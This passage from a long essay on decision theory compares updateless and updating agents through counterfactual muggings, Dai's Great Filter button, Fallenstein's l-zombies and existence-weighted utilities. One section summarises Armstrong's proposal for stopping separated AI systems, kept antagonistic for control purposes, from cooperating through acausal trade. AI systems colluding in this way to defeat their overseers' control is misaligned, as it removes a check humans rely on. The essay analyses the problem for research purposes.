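The size of this exception depends on what counts as a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the predictor's forecast even if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone, because something sure to act exactly as the agent does may deserve to be treated as a copy of it. If so, when the forecast in the coin case is accurate, the agent can never be certain that the engineers built it, so it has a reason to pay. Armstrong once argued that it should make no difference whether a predictor simulates an agent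 or forecasts its choice in some other way. He now thinks that argument is wrong, and his case for updating holds only if the difference matters.

In the second situation, a large network of existing agents has committed to the universal bargain and enforces it. If the network would withhold more than 1 unit of future trade from an agent that refuses in the coin case, the agent gains by complying. Armstrong does not regard this as a counterexample, because the gain depends on what others will do to the agent after its creation.

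In the last situation, modal realism is true, so all possible worlds are as real as this one, and the agent cares about what happens in worlds where it never existed. It is then worth giving up 1 unit here to obtain 10 units there. Armstrong considers this ordinary acausal trade, in which agents who cannot affect one another each do their part because they expect the other to do the same. He sees no philosophical difference between separate worlds and regions of a single world that are too far apart to interact.

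### Mutual insurance among possible agents

If possible agents all follow Armstrong's argument, they are collectively worse off under the prior than they could be. Suppose exactly one of a hundred equally likely agents, each with different values, will come to exist and control 100 units of resources. Let each agent's utility be the square root of the resources anyone devotes to its values.

If the agent that exists keeps everything, each possible agent has an expected utility of 1/100 × √100 = 0.1. If it divides the resources equally among all hundred sets of values, each possible agent receives a utility of √1 = 1 for certain. The deal raises every possible agent's expected utility tenfold, so each has a selfish reason to want it. But it reduces the utility of the agent that exists from 10 to 1.

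This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. An EDT agent playing against its own copy cooperates because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will too, and it benefits if the copy does. The existing agent gains nothing comparable from the insurance bargain. The other ninety-nine agents might have kept their side of it, but only in worlds that the existing agent knows are not actual.

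The bargain also becomes more demanding as the pool of possible agents grows. With N equally likely agents, the one that exists is left with a utility of 10/√N, or 0.01 if N is a million. An agent that tried to insure every possible set of values would devote almost all its resources to values that nobody holds. It would also need to know which agents had been possible and how likely each had been, and agents might disagree about that. The gain under the prior may still be real, and a smaller pool would avoid the worst of these difficulties, but they make it hard to say which bargain an agent would break by refusing.

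People who already exist can insure one another in this way if they act in time. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses agreements made before a possible intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress in AI. It points out that some deals benefit all parties only while they share the same uncertainty. Many people think it best to postpone lasting agreements until everyone knows more and has reflected further, but waiting could waste much of the expected value of these deals. The remedy is to sign them early, which possible agents cannot do.

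## The case against updating: choosing the policy that was best beforehand

Possible agents cannot sign an agreement in advance, but on the updateless position they do not need to, because an updateless agent does what it would have promised to do, whether or not it ever had the chance to promise. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* lists not needing to precommit as one of the main advantages of updateless theories.

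For a gambler who existed before the coin landed, choosing the policy that was best beforehand only extends ordinary prudence. The claim is bolder when the decisive event happened before the agent existed, because the agent was never in a position where the promise would have looked good. Much of the case for this bolder claim comes from an exchange that Wei Dai and Benja Fallenstein began in 2010, though Fallenstein later changed sides.

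### Dai's two filters

The doomsday button that Hanson and Dai argued about is the second half of a longer argument. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (Dai 2010) starts with a case in which the agent is alive throughout. Omega will apply a filter either one minute from now or in five years, by tossing a fair coin and wiping out humanity if it lands heads. One day before the five years are up, the agent's later self chooses between the two dates, and Omega acts on a forecast of that choice.

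Today's agent wants its later self to choose the late date, which gives everyone an even chance of five extra years and has no downside. But if the later self updates on having survived, it reasons that choosing the early date means the toss happened almost five years ago and humanity survived, while choosing the late date means an even chance of extinction tomorrow. It therefore chooses the early date, which today's agent hopes it won't do. Dai calls this a time inconsistency and concludes that the later self should choose the late date.

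The button moves the early date back to a million years ago. Let M be the value of the last million years of life on Earth and F the value of everything still to come. With an infallible predictor, the policies are worth:

Press: ½ × (M + F) + ½ × M

Refuse: ½ × (M + F) + ½ × 0

Pressing is better by ½M if the million years were worth having. Dai sees no structural difference between the two cases. The later self in the first case and the person at the button both know that the early destruction did not happen. If that knowledge doesn't justify choosing the early date in the first case, it doesn't justify refusing to press the button either.

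The comparison also suggests why updating on survival can look better than it is. Survivors who refuse will all go on living, while half of those who press will die. Survivors see no harm from refusing because all of it occurs on planets where nobody is left to record it.

Dai's result depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy, however. If the predictor wrongly forecasts a press, someone who refuses keeps the future even though the coin landed heads, because the device is still waiting for a press. If the predictor is right with probability q under either policy, pressing is better under the prior only if F is less than (2q − 1)/(1 − q) times M. At 99 per cent accuracy, F must be less than 98 times M. Someone who values the future a thousand times as much as the last million years should therefore refuse even without updating, unless the predictor is right more than about 99.9 per cent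 of the time.

Dai used the button to make a point about real evidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that he hoped probes would find Mars lifeless, since fossils there would suggest that life begins easily and that the Great Filter still lies ahead. Dai rejected both this view and Hanson's, and blamed them on SSA and SIA and on asking what we should expect to experience. He proposed instead that we think of ourselves as acting in every universe that contains a copy of us, and choose according to how we want all those universes to turn out.

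This makes little difference to what people should do about the filter. Work on preventing late filters helps the universes that have them and wastes resources in universes with only early ones. Dai thinks the work can still be justified because copies of us are more common in universes with late filters. Hanson reached the same conclusion using SIA.

Dai's point is weak as an argument about what counts as good or bad news. One commenter preferred a late coin toss to an early one, other things being equal, but most preferred an early toss known to have landed safely. Dai conceded to Hanson that he didn't really know why people call anything good or bad news, and that he might be wrong. That concession doesn't affect the argument for pressing the button, which is about what to choose.

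A more damaging comment was that the two cases differ. In the first, the agent can commit today to choosing the late date, but in the second, nobody could have made the commitment a million years ago, which is Armstrong's complaint about insurance that comes too late. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that leading agents to disaster does not count against a decision rule if it happens only when they cannot bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) works out what this principle would imply for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. If Meacham is right, the updating agent is still open to criticism even though it had no earlier chance to commit, but showing that refusing is a mistake takes a further argument.

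Another commenter objected that "I don't exist" in a universe with an early filter, so nothing the commenter does can affect it. Dai's wording invites the objection. An Earth destroyed a million years ago contains no copy of the agent to act through, only the results of a forecast. Anyone who defends pressing has to explain how a choice can matter in a world where nobody makes it.

### Fallenstein in 2010: no reason ever to commit

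Fallenstein's first reply to Dai accepted updateless choice, but only from a certain moment in the agent's life. Fallenstein thought the most convincing argument for it was that an agent able to rewrite its own code would make itself updateless.

A variant of the counterfactual mugging shows how strong that argument is. To win $10,000 on heads, the agent must pay $1 before the toss as well as $100 on tails. Before the toss, the deal looks excellent, so the agent pays the dollar. After tails, the $100 looks like a pure loss, so an updating agent refuses to pay it. Omega foresees this and pays nothing on heads, so the agent loses its dollar whichever way the coin lands. Fallenstein concluded that acting on the information the agent had before the toss is the best of several bad alternatives.

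An agent that never had the earlier information cannot lose money in this way. It never paid the first dollar, and it would not have gained at any point in its life by making a commitment. Fallenstein therefore saw no reason for it to act on what an imaginary predecessor would have known a million years ago.

Fallenstein made the point against Dai with a thought experiment in which someone builds an AI and Omega offers the AI a button. A million years ago, Omega calculated a distant digit of pi. If the digit was odd, Omega built a device that will destroy the solar system if the AI presses the button. If it was even, Omega predicted what the AI would do and acted at once, without simulating the AI's builder.

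| Digit | AI presses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Everyone dies now | Nothing happens |
| Even | Omega turned the star Alpha Centauri purple | Omega destroyed the Earth a million years ago |

The builder can see that the Earth is still here and that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. Neither outcome in the bottom row occurred, so the digit is odd and an AI that presses will kill everyone. Fallenstein added the star after readers pointed out that, in the original version, survival alone did not show that the digit was odd, because an even digit and an AI that presses would also have left the Earth intact.

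Fallenstein thought the AI should be updateless but start from a prior that includes what its builder already knows. Dai asked how anyone could arrange this. The builder doesn't know which digit Omega will choose, so they can't program in the fact that it is odd. Telling the AI that the star looks normal doesn't help either, because Omega made its forecast by asking what the AI would do after receiving that information. Fallenstein suggested giving the AI a low prior probability for any world with a purple Alpha Centauri. The AI can then work out that the digit is odd when Omega explains the rules.

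This example mixes the question of whether to give weight to the other side of a coin with the question of whether to give weight to false arithmetic. Someone might say yes to the first and no to the second. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had already replaced Nesov's coin with a digit of pi, and *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that, to the agent's algorithm, the request then looks more like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. When Fallenstein returned to the problem in 2014, the purple star depended on a coin.

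The argument from self-rewriting doesn't determine how far back the prior should go. Suppose one agent starts with everything its builder knows and never revises that prior when choosing. Another starts with a prior that leaves out even the existence of the Earth. Neither has a reason, by its own prior, to replace itself with the other. *Understanding Trust* studies several versions of updateless decision theory and examines which properties of an agent persist over time, including when the agent can modify itself. Either agent could pass a test of that sort, so the case for a prior that goes further back needs some other support.

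### Reasoners that nobody runs

Fallenstein found that support in what he called an l-zombie, short for "logical philosophical zombie". The name alludes to the philosophical zombie, a being with a normal human body and brain but no consciousness. An l-zombie has no body, because it is a person who could have existed but doesn't. More exactly, it is a program that would compute that person's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does, so nobody has those thoughts.

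If an l-zombie's program ran, it would produce the sentence "I am conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie", just as a real person would. Unless the universe is enormous, most possible people never exist. So if we may not treat our experiences as evidence that we exist, we should conclude that we are almost certainly l-zombies.

Fallenstein was unwilling to accept this and proposed a justification for updating. If everyone, real or merely possible, reasons "I think, therefore I am", the l-zombies (those who are merely possible) will be wrong, but nobody experiences their mistakes. Every such thought that anyone actually has is correct. On this view, updating on one's existence is an acceptable rule because its errors do no harm.

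That justification fails when a predictor acts on what an l-zombie would do. In Fallenstein's main example, Omega tosses a coin with only a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose between saving humanity, by creating a benevolent AI, and destroying it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted the agent would choose on heads. If saving humanity is worth 1 and destroying it is worth 0, then with an infallible predictor the two policies are worth, under the prior:

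Choose "save" on heads: 1/1000 × 1 + 999/1000 × 0 = 0.001

Choose "destroy" on heads: 1/1000 × 0 + 999/1000 × 1 = 0.999

After an agent updates on heads, it values "save" at 1 and "destroy" at 0. This can conflict with the best policy under the prior even if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts either policy correctly with probability q, "destroy" is better under the prior when q exceeds 0.5005.

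An agent that expected this offer tomorrow would rewrite itself today to choose "destroy", and Fallenstein would have agreed with that in 2010. The disputed version moves the coin toss a million years into the past and adds that, on tails, Omega would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. Everyone who has ever looked at the star and not seen purple has therefore had evidence that the coin landed heads. In 2010, Fallenstein concluded from this that nobody had ever had a motive to commit to "destroy", so nobody should choose it.

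In 2014, Fallenstein came to think "destroy" was probably the right choice even here. If the coin had landed tails, nobody would have looked at an ordinary Alpha Centauri and then heard Omega's offer. But the program for such a person, an l-zombie, would still be a definite mathematical object, and Omega's forecast of what it would do would decide humanity's fate. The real person and the l-zombie follow the same procedure, so one can't update without the other. A procedure that reasons "I exist, so the coin landed heads, so I should save humanity" gets humanity destroyed in 999 cases out of 1,000.

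The coin case has the same structure. If the engineers never build the agent, its design is an l-zombie, and the predictor's gift depends on what that l-zombie would do.

An l-zombie can be a version of an agent that does exist. In the earlier-gift case with a reliable record, suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent would refuse after reading that the gift was made, and so makes no gift. Then the version of the agent that reads of a gift never exists. Fallenstein's argument therefore covers both the agent's absence from other worlds and what it knows of its own past.

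The l-zombie argument does not show that the person who actually answers Omega gains anything, and that person knowingly destroys humanity. Armstrong could accept every step about the l-zombie and still say that an existing agent has no reason to make sacrifices for benefits in a world that isn't real. But the argument does remove one defence of updating, that the rule is safe because it misleads only reasoners who don't exist. When a predictor is involved, those reasoners' mistakes can harm real people.

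### Whether an unrun program decides anything

Several readers thought the argument was wrong to assume that l-zombies reach conclusions. A program that nobody runs concludes nothing, just as a pocket calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, however sure we are that it works. Such a program therefore cannot wrongly conclude that it exists, and anyone who thinks "I am not an l-zombie" is right.

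Scott Garrabrant answered that a decision procedure has an output, which we may not know, even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The reader who had brought up the calculator accepted this as long as "output" meant what the procedure would produce if someone ran it. Another reader compared it to asking what a field would have yielded with a different fertiliser, a standard question in statistics.

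The weaker reading is enough for the predictor, because Omega needs to know only what the agent would do, and there can be a fact about that even if a program has no thoughts until it is run. But this reading only partly answers the objection. The person talking to Omega is running, and so has evidence that an abstract program lacks. Fallenstein asks that person to choose as the procedure should, without using the evidence. Someone who thinks that people, not procedures, make choices can agree with Garrabrant about outputs and still update.

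A related worry is that no predictor could know the output without running the program. Working out every step of a program by hand amounts to running it, so if the predictor does that, the supposed l-zombie is a simulated person and the exception for simulations applies. Fallenstein replied that a predictor could rely on less, such as what somebody has written about similar problems. Another reader gave the example of a program that has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. Someone who has never seen its code can guess that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000.

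Guesses of that kind can be good but not infallible. One critic of the 2010 argument observed that for any shortcut method of prediction, somebody could design a mind that it gets wrong. This hardly matters for the biased coin, where 51 per cent accuracy is enough. It matters more for Dai's button, where a valuable enough future requires a nearly perfect predictor. If only a full simulation can be that accurate, the same exception applies to the button, and the case is no longer an argument against updating.

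The argument does not require l-zombies to exist, and Fallenstein doubts that they do. The universe is probably infinite, in which case every physically possible brain exists somewhere. *SUDT* argues that the case for not updating is then even stronger, because the other versions of the agent are real people.

### Knowing the colour without knowing what it means

Fallenstein also told a version of the million-year-old coin story in which the sky is blue, but Omega would have turned it green if the coin had landed the other way. A reader questioned the 2010 argument's premise that people had always had enough information to see that committing was pointless. A prior can include the fact that the sky is blue without including what this implies. Although everybody has seen the sky, nobody knew that its colour revealed the result of a coin toss until Omega explained the connection. An agent that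 also declines to update on such connections will choose as if it had not heard the explanation.

The same point applies to the star. Suppose that, before Omega speaks, an agent knows that Alpha Centauri isn't purple but thinks Omega was equally likely to use purple as the sign of heads or of tails. The colour then gives it no evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads is still 1/1000. Committing to choose "destroy" if Omega says the coin landed heads would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.999. The agent could therefore have gained by committing itself before Omega spoke, and the 2014 conclusion follows without l-zombies.

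The reader who raised the point drew the opposite conclusion and recommended refusing Omega's demand. The reader argued that refusing would change only the circumstances in which Omega makes the demand, not the chance of a good future. This would be right if Omega's forecast affected only whom it approached. In the purple-star case, the forecast also determines whether humanity survives if the coin lands tails, so not knowing what the colour means favours choosing "destroy".

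The repair does not work for agents whose existence is at stake. People can live under either colour of star, so someone who sees one colour can wonder which result it stands for. In the coin case, the predictor's gift always goes to a world without the agent. Even if the agent doesn't know whether heads or tails led the engineers to build it, it knows that it is in the world where someone asks for the unit. Handing over the unit is therefore worth −1 however the engineers labelled the coin. If the deal predates the agent's creation, the case for honouring it has to rest on the l-zombie argument or on a direct preference for policies that were best under the prior.

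### Choosing "destroy" and being sorry

Some readers of *SUDT* suspected that the dispute was about values. One suggested that an agent might not care about worlds it doesn't inhabit, in which case it would be right to choose "save". Fallenstein agreed that "save" is right for someone with those values, but did not share them. Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie whose choice could still affect the real world, and felt no inclination to stop caring what happened there.

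Fallenstein still allowed some updating. The l-zombies' false beliefs do harm only when someone acts on what the l-zombies would choose. A person can therefore believe that the coin landed heads and still choose the policy that was best before the toss.

Fallenstein's advice was to choose "destroy" and be deeply sad about it, because feelings should match what the agent believes. Under the prior, this policy almost certainly saves humanity, but if the coin landed tails, nobody is there to feel cheerful about it. The only person who can feel anything about the choice is in the heads world, where the choice is about to kill everyone. One reader disagreed, holding that a person who has made the right moral choice should be glad, because feelings ought to match preferences.

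Fallenstein ultimately drew the same distinction about Dai's button, agreeing with Dai that one should press it and give humanity its million years. But Fallenstein thought that the person who presses it has no reason to be happy about it, and that someone who learns that the Great Filter probably lies ahead has no reason to welcome the news.

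## The view that updating is a change in what the agent cares about

A short calculation shows why "save" is right for an agent that doesn't care about worlds it doesn't inhabit, as one reader of *SUDT* suggested. Let g be the value of a good future in the agent's own world, b the value of a bad one, and n the value of any other world, however it turns out. If the agent exists only when Fallenstein's biased coin lands heads, the two policies are worth:

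Save: 1/1000 × g + 999/1000 × n

Destroy: 1/1000 × b + 999/1000 × n

The last terms are equal, so "save" is better whenever g is greater than b. The agent chooses as an updating agent would, although it still gives heads a probability of 1/1000.

On this account, an agent that updates on its own existence stops caring about worlds where it doesn't exist, but still considers them as probable as before. Fallenstein thought this idea had to be answered before the argument from l-zombies could be convincing.

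### Why the two agents choose alike

The idea can be written as a formula. Let m(world) be 1 if the agent exists in that world and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that values only the worlds containing it multiplies each utility by m and otherwise calculates from the prior:

Weighted EU(policy) = Σ P(world) × m(world) × U(outcome of the policy in that world)

An agent that conditions on its own existence calculates the same sum and then divides it by Σ P(world) × m(world), the total probability of the worlds that contain the agent. If the agent's existence doesn't depend on its policy, this total is the same positive number for every policy, so dividing by it cannot change which policy scores highest.

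In the coin case, the existence-weighted value of paying is ½ × 1 × (−1) + ½ × 0 × 9.9 = −½, and the value of refusing is 0. The engineers build the agent with probability ½, and dividing both values by ½ gives the −1 and 0 that an updating agent calculates, so both agents refuse.

As long as the condition holds, an agent's choices cannot reveal which kind it is. Even a bet on the engineers' coin would not distinguish the two, because the existence-weighted agent does not care about winnings in the world where it was never built. It will stake almost anything on having been built, although it still gives that a probability of ½ in its calculations.

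The same method works for SIA if m is the number of copies instead of 1. A world with two copies counts twice as much, which affects choices in the same way as doubling its probability. Updateless decision theory (UDT) treats rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists this among the theory's open problems. Dai asks whether it is right and, if so, where the preferences are supposed to come from.

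The redescription also works in reverse. People usually describe an updateless agent as caring about every possible world in proportion to its prior probability. One could also say that it cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there scores highest on a fixed formula. The agent behaves the same under either description, so behaviour alone cannot show whether updating is a matter of values or belief.

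### What such an agent has to be indifferent to

Existence-weighting differs from ordinary selfishness because the agent may care a great deal about strangers in its own world, including those who died before its creation. In the earlier-gift case, the agent exists whether or not the predictor supplies the gift, so m is always 1 and the weighting, like the weak update, changes nothing.

The agent is completely indifferent to worlds in which it does not exist. A parent with these values would give up nothing to prevent a disaster in a world where their children were born but they themselves were not.

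The indifference must extend further to reproduce updating on everything the agent knows. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent exists whichever way the coin lands. To justify refusing to pay after tails, m must be 0 in the heads world, even though someone with the agent's name, history and friends lives there. Fallenstein pointed out that such an agent would not care about a version of itself that was identical until five seconds ago and then had a different experience. Such an agent is possible, but Fallenstein doubted that any readers were like that.

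On this reading, some disputes about predictors are not disputes about values. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma may cooperate even though each cares only about its own prison sentence. The value reading concerns worlds that the agent has evidence against, but both players in the prisoner's dilemma are in the same world.

### The value of not existing

The two agents can choose differently when the agent's policy affects whether it exists. One reason is that utility has no natural zero, so adding the same number to the utility of every outcome should not change an agent's preferences. Existence-weighting, however, gives worlds without the agent a value of exactly zero, so the choice of zero point can change which policy the agent prefers.

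In Fallenstein's example, Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a particular button. Suppose that Omega is infallible and that the world is worth 3 with the agent in it and 4 without. Subtracting 5 from both values gives −2 and −1, which describe the same preferences.

| | Press, so Omega creates the agent | Refuse, so Omega does not | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
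| Original scale | 3 | 4 | Refuse |
| Original scale, existence-weighted | 3 | 0 | Press |
| Shifted scale | −2 | −1 | Refuse |
| Shifted scale, existence-weighted | −2 | 0 | Refuse |

An ordinary updateless agent refuses to bring itself into existence on either scale, because the world is one unit better without it. The existence-weighted agent brings itself into existence on the first scale and prevents its own existence on the second, even though both scales describe the same preferences.

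Adding a constant k to every utility raises the weighted value of a policy by k times the probability that the agent exists under that policy. If that probability is the same for every policy, the constant cancels out, so the problem never appears in the coin case. If the probability varies, a large positive k favours policies that make the agent more likely to exist, and a large negative k favours policies that make it less likely to exist.

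Conditioning does not have this problem with the constant. Suppose Omega is right only 99 per cent of the time, so the agent has some chance of existing under either policy, and pressing the button has no other effect. An agent that conditions on existing values both policies at 3 on the first scale and at −2 on the second, so it is indifferent on both scales. But if Omega is infallible, the formula is undefined for the policy of refusing, because there are no worlds to condition on and it divides zero by zero.

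Fallenstein took the zero point as a sign that existence-weighting does not faithfully represent updating. Updating does not require an agent to judge how good it is not to exist. If an agent adopts these utilities only to imitate updating, Fallenstein said in the discussion of *SUDT*, it is odd that a new number should influence its decisions.

Someone who really has these values can give the number a meaning. They might hold that any world without them is exactly as good as a dull but bearable life, and set the zero there. On Fallenstein's view, a decision theory isn't meant to correct such values. But the number is then a substantive preference, and few people would recognise it as theirs, since it makes a paradise without them exactly as good as a catastrophe without them. Fallenstein also described a case in which the weighting gives a bad answer wherever the zero is set.

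### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

*Acausal trade barriers* (Armstrong 2015) describes another way to change an agent's values. Armstrong was working on methods of controlling AI systems that rely on the systems being antagonistic to one another. Acausal trade could defeat those methods, so he wanted a utility function that would make such trades unattractive.

His example has two agents in separate places with no causal contact. Clippy values only paperclips and Stapley only staples. Each can cooperate by making 10 of the item the other values, or defect by making 1 of the item it values itself. The two agents are otherwise identical and know it, so each reasons that they will both cooperate or both defect. Each gets 10 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, so they cooperate.

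Armstrong then supposes that an almost certain event X switches Clippy on, and that Clippy never runs if X fails to happen. He replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | not X)

The subtracted term is the expected number of paperclips if nobody had ever switched Clippy on. Armstrong changes Stapley's utility in the same way, using a separate event Y.

| Both agents | Paperclips | Paperclips expected if Clippy had never run | p′ |
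|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third column contains a 10 because Stapley cannot know whether Clippy is running. A Stapley that cooperates makes ten paperclips even if X fails, so Clippy gets no credit for them. If both agents defect, the single paperclip would not exist without Clippy. Clippy now prefers defecting, by 1 to 0, and Stapley reasons the same way.

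The subtracted term depends on Clippy's policy, because Stapley's choice is correlated with Clippy's. If the term were constant, it would lower both rows equally and the agents would go on cooperating.

Existence-weighting would not prevent this trade. Clippy is almost certain to exist, so its weighted utility is still about 10 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Armstrong's version also has no zero-point problem, because a constant added to p is also added to the expected value that he subtracts from it, so it cancels.

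### What the subtraction does to the past

The expected value of Armstrong's modified utility is the probability of X times the difference between the expected utility if someone switches the agent on and the expected utility if nobody does. In the coin case, paying is worth ½ × (−1 − 9.9) = −5.45 and refusing is worth ½ × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05, so the agent refuses.

This agent also refuses in the earlier-gift case, without any cutoff. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the engineers fail to switch the agent on at time 10. The predictor acts at time 5 and cannot tell whether they will fail, so an agent disposed to pay can expect 9.9 units from the gift whether or not it is switched on. If it is switched on, it gives up one unit and expects 8.9, so paying makes a difference of −1, while refusing makes a difference of 0. Whatever happened before the switch would have happened without the agent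 as well, so it doesn't affect the difference the agent makes.

This makes the subtraction a closer match for full updating than existence-weighting is, because one change of values covers both cases. It resembles CDT, and one reader asked when valuing only what happens because one exists would differ from valuing only what one causes. One example from the discussion under the post is a trading partner who can check whether the agent exists. If Stapley made paperclips only after confirming that Clippy was running, there would be none without Clippy. Cooperating would then be worth 10 to Clippy and defecting 1, so the trade would go ahead, whereas a CDT agent would still defect. According to another comment, CDT is unstable, but one could add the subtraction to a stable decision theory.

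The formula counts good things in the world without the agent against its utility and bad things in its favour, so the agent is not merely indifferent to that world. In a variant of the coin case, an infallible predictor destroys 10 units if the engineers don't build the agent, but only if the agent would have given up its 1 unit. Updateless and existence-weighted agents both refuse to give it up. Armstrong's agent values giving up the unit at ½ × (−1 + 10) = 4.5 and refusing at 0, so it gives up the unit to make the other world worse. Making that world less probable does not change this, because the agent gives full weight to the difference between the two worlds however unlikely it was that the engineers wouldn't build it.

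Armstrong's readers also objected that the formula only moves the problem of defining "I" into the definition of X, since X is the event that switches on Clippy in particular. Armstrong answered that events are much easier to define than identities. Engineers can specify that a certain button press fails to start the machine, and the agent can condition on that failure even if it almost never happens.

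The same reader worried that an agent rewarded for its own impact might replace every other paperclip maker with its own subagents to take the credit. Armstrong thought his formula avoided this, and a small example supports him. If a rival would make 5 paperclips anyway, and Clippy replaces it with a subagent that makes 5, the total is 5 with or without Clippy. The difference is zero, the same as if Clippy had left the rival alone.

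Another reader found the result trivial, because anyone who can choose the agents' utility functions can make them defect. Armstrong's method does at least remove the gains from trade without anyone having to work out beforehand what they are. But engineers impose this change. An agent with Clippy's original values would have no reason to make it, because it would lose nine out of ten paperclips.

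### Caring less without ceasing to care

Between full concern for worlds without oneself and none at all, there is room for a discount. Dai suggested this in reply to Fallenstein and illustrated it with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have paid $101 on heads. An updateless agent that values money in proportion to its amount pays, for an expected gain of 50 cents. If the agent gives the other world a weight of w relative to its own, and Omega predicts perfectly, paying is worth

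½ × w × $101 − ½ × $100

This is negative when w is below 100/101 (about 0.99), so a discount of one per cent is enough to make the agent refuse.

With Nesov's stakes of $10,000 against $100, the agent refuses only if w is below 0.01. In the coin case the threshold is about 0.102, the same as in the earlier-gift case for an agent that discounts events before its creation. With Fallenstein's biased coin and an infallible Omega, the agent chooses "save" only if it gives the other world less than 1/999 of the weight of its own. An agent that gives the other world any positive weight will accept a deal if that world stands to gain enough. So partial caring can explain why people balk at small muggings, but it cannot support the general claim that worlds without the agent don't matter.

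Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into an updateless part concerned with other people and a part concerned with oneself that changes with observations. Such an agent would give Omega $100 if the $10,000 would have gone to famine relief, but not if the money would have gone to its counterpart. It also pays in the coin case if the units are meals for other people. Goods that only the agent can enjoy cannot exist in a world without it, so whatever a predictor supplies there must be of value to someone or something else.

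### Freezing or rewinding selfish values

Dai was looking for a compromise because he thought a fully updateless agent could not be selfish in the ordinary way. Two copies of an updateless agent have the same utility function and agree about how much each of them matters, whereas each copy of a typical human would care more about itself than about the other.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

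- The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner.
- The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, but it includes a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

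The last design is full updating carried out on values instead of probabilities. When the agent sees tails, it stops caring about everyone who saw heads, so it refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. According to Dai, an agent whose utility depends on its perceptions also refuses, and neither design is reflectively consistent, meaning an agent built either way would choose to change itself. The design with the fixed description is reflectively consistent, but it can't be how humans work, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

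A case from the discussion shows that the inconsistency can arise without a predictor. Someone is about to copy an egoist, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects that it could become either copy, so it wants the chooser to give the other copy 2 units. But the chooser, also an egoist, takes the 1 unit. The original would therefore prefer to become some other kind of agent before it is copied.

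One reader replied that selfishness needs only a pointer to oneself, not a description. For example, a file position stored on a computer refers to whatever that computer holds at that position, even if someone moves the machine. This may explain how a newborn can have selfish values. It does not help with copying, because each copy's pointer picks out a different person, which is why the copies disagree.

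An AI of the third design would decide to stop its values from changing further. Its present values are best served if its later selves keep them, so it would turn itself into the second design, with a fixed copy of what it cares about now. Dai calls this freezing. A human might instead think that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and undo the changes by rewinding. Someone who rewinds to before the first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai also considers leaving the inconsistency alone, because people may value having a decision theory that isn't too alien. He did not know which option to recommend.

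This choice determines whether the agent pays in the coin case. Suppose the agent's first observation is that it exists, and it freezes its values immediately afterwards. It has already stopped caring about the world where it doesn't exist, so it refuses to pay, though it will pay in muggings that depend on future coin tosses. If it rewinds to before that observation, the 10 units in the other world count in full, so it pays.

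Dai returned to the question in a 2024 exchange with DiGiovanni. Suppose someone resolves that, if they ever become convinced of updatelessness, they will adopt the prior they hold today. Once convinced, they may reflect that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the idea, and that they didn't only by accident. Dai saw nothing to stop them from correcting the accident by going back to the prior they held at fifteen. DiGiovanni replied that the accident was a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, not from the person's present standpoint.

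According to a reply to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, selfishness among copies is a failure of rationality similar to hyperbolic discounting. People who discount this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110. Their present and future selves disagree, and on this view rational agents should settle such disagreements by internal negotiation. That is plausible for copies with a common past, since their original could have settled the matter for them. It is less plausible in the coin case, where the world without the agent contains no copy to negotiate with.

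Rewinding beyond the agent's origin raises its own difficulty. An agent that disregards so much that it no longer knows who or where it is may not know what it values either. It could look for a policy that does well by all the values it might turn out to have, but then it needs a way to compare them. Suppose it is equally likely to end up valuing only meals or only books, and must choose between a policy that yields 10 meals in the first case and one that yields 3 books in the second. Neither set of values contains an exchange rate between meals and books. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so counting half-books instead of books would double the second policy's score.

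Early work on updateless choice avoided this difficulty by assuming that an agent's preferences are fixed and separate from its knowledge, so that it can return to an earlier state of belief and keep its values. The assumption fits the coin case, where the engineers settle what the agent will value before they toss the coin. It fits Armstrong's example of the agents V and V′ less well, because the same chance event decides both who is born and what they value. It also fits people badly, since they acquire many of their values from experience. Someone who returned to their state of belief before any experience would have few values with which to choose a policy.

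## What counts as before the agent existed

An agent that freezes its values at its creation, or whose utility starts then, has to know when it was created. Most agents have several plausible creation dates. Causal reasoning or a reliable record can make an agent disregard the past without such a date.

### Four dates for one program

Suppose the engineers in the earlier-gift case finish the agent's code at time 4 and switch it on at time 10. At time 11 they install a small patch that doesn't change how it chooses. At time 12 someone asks for the unit, and the agent starts considering the request. The table shows what an EDT agent does if it doesn't know whether the predictor supplied the 10 units.

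| Cutoff | People use the units before time 10 | Between 10 and 11 | Between 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers finish the code (time 4) | Pays | Pays | Pays |
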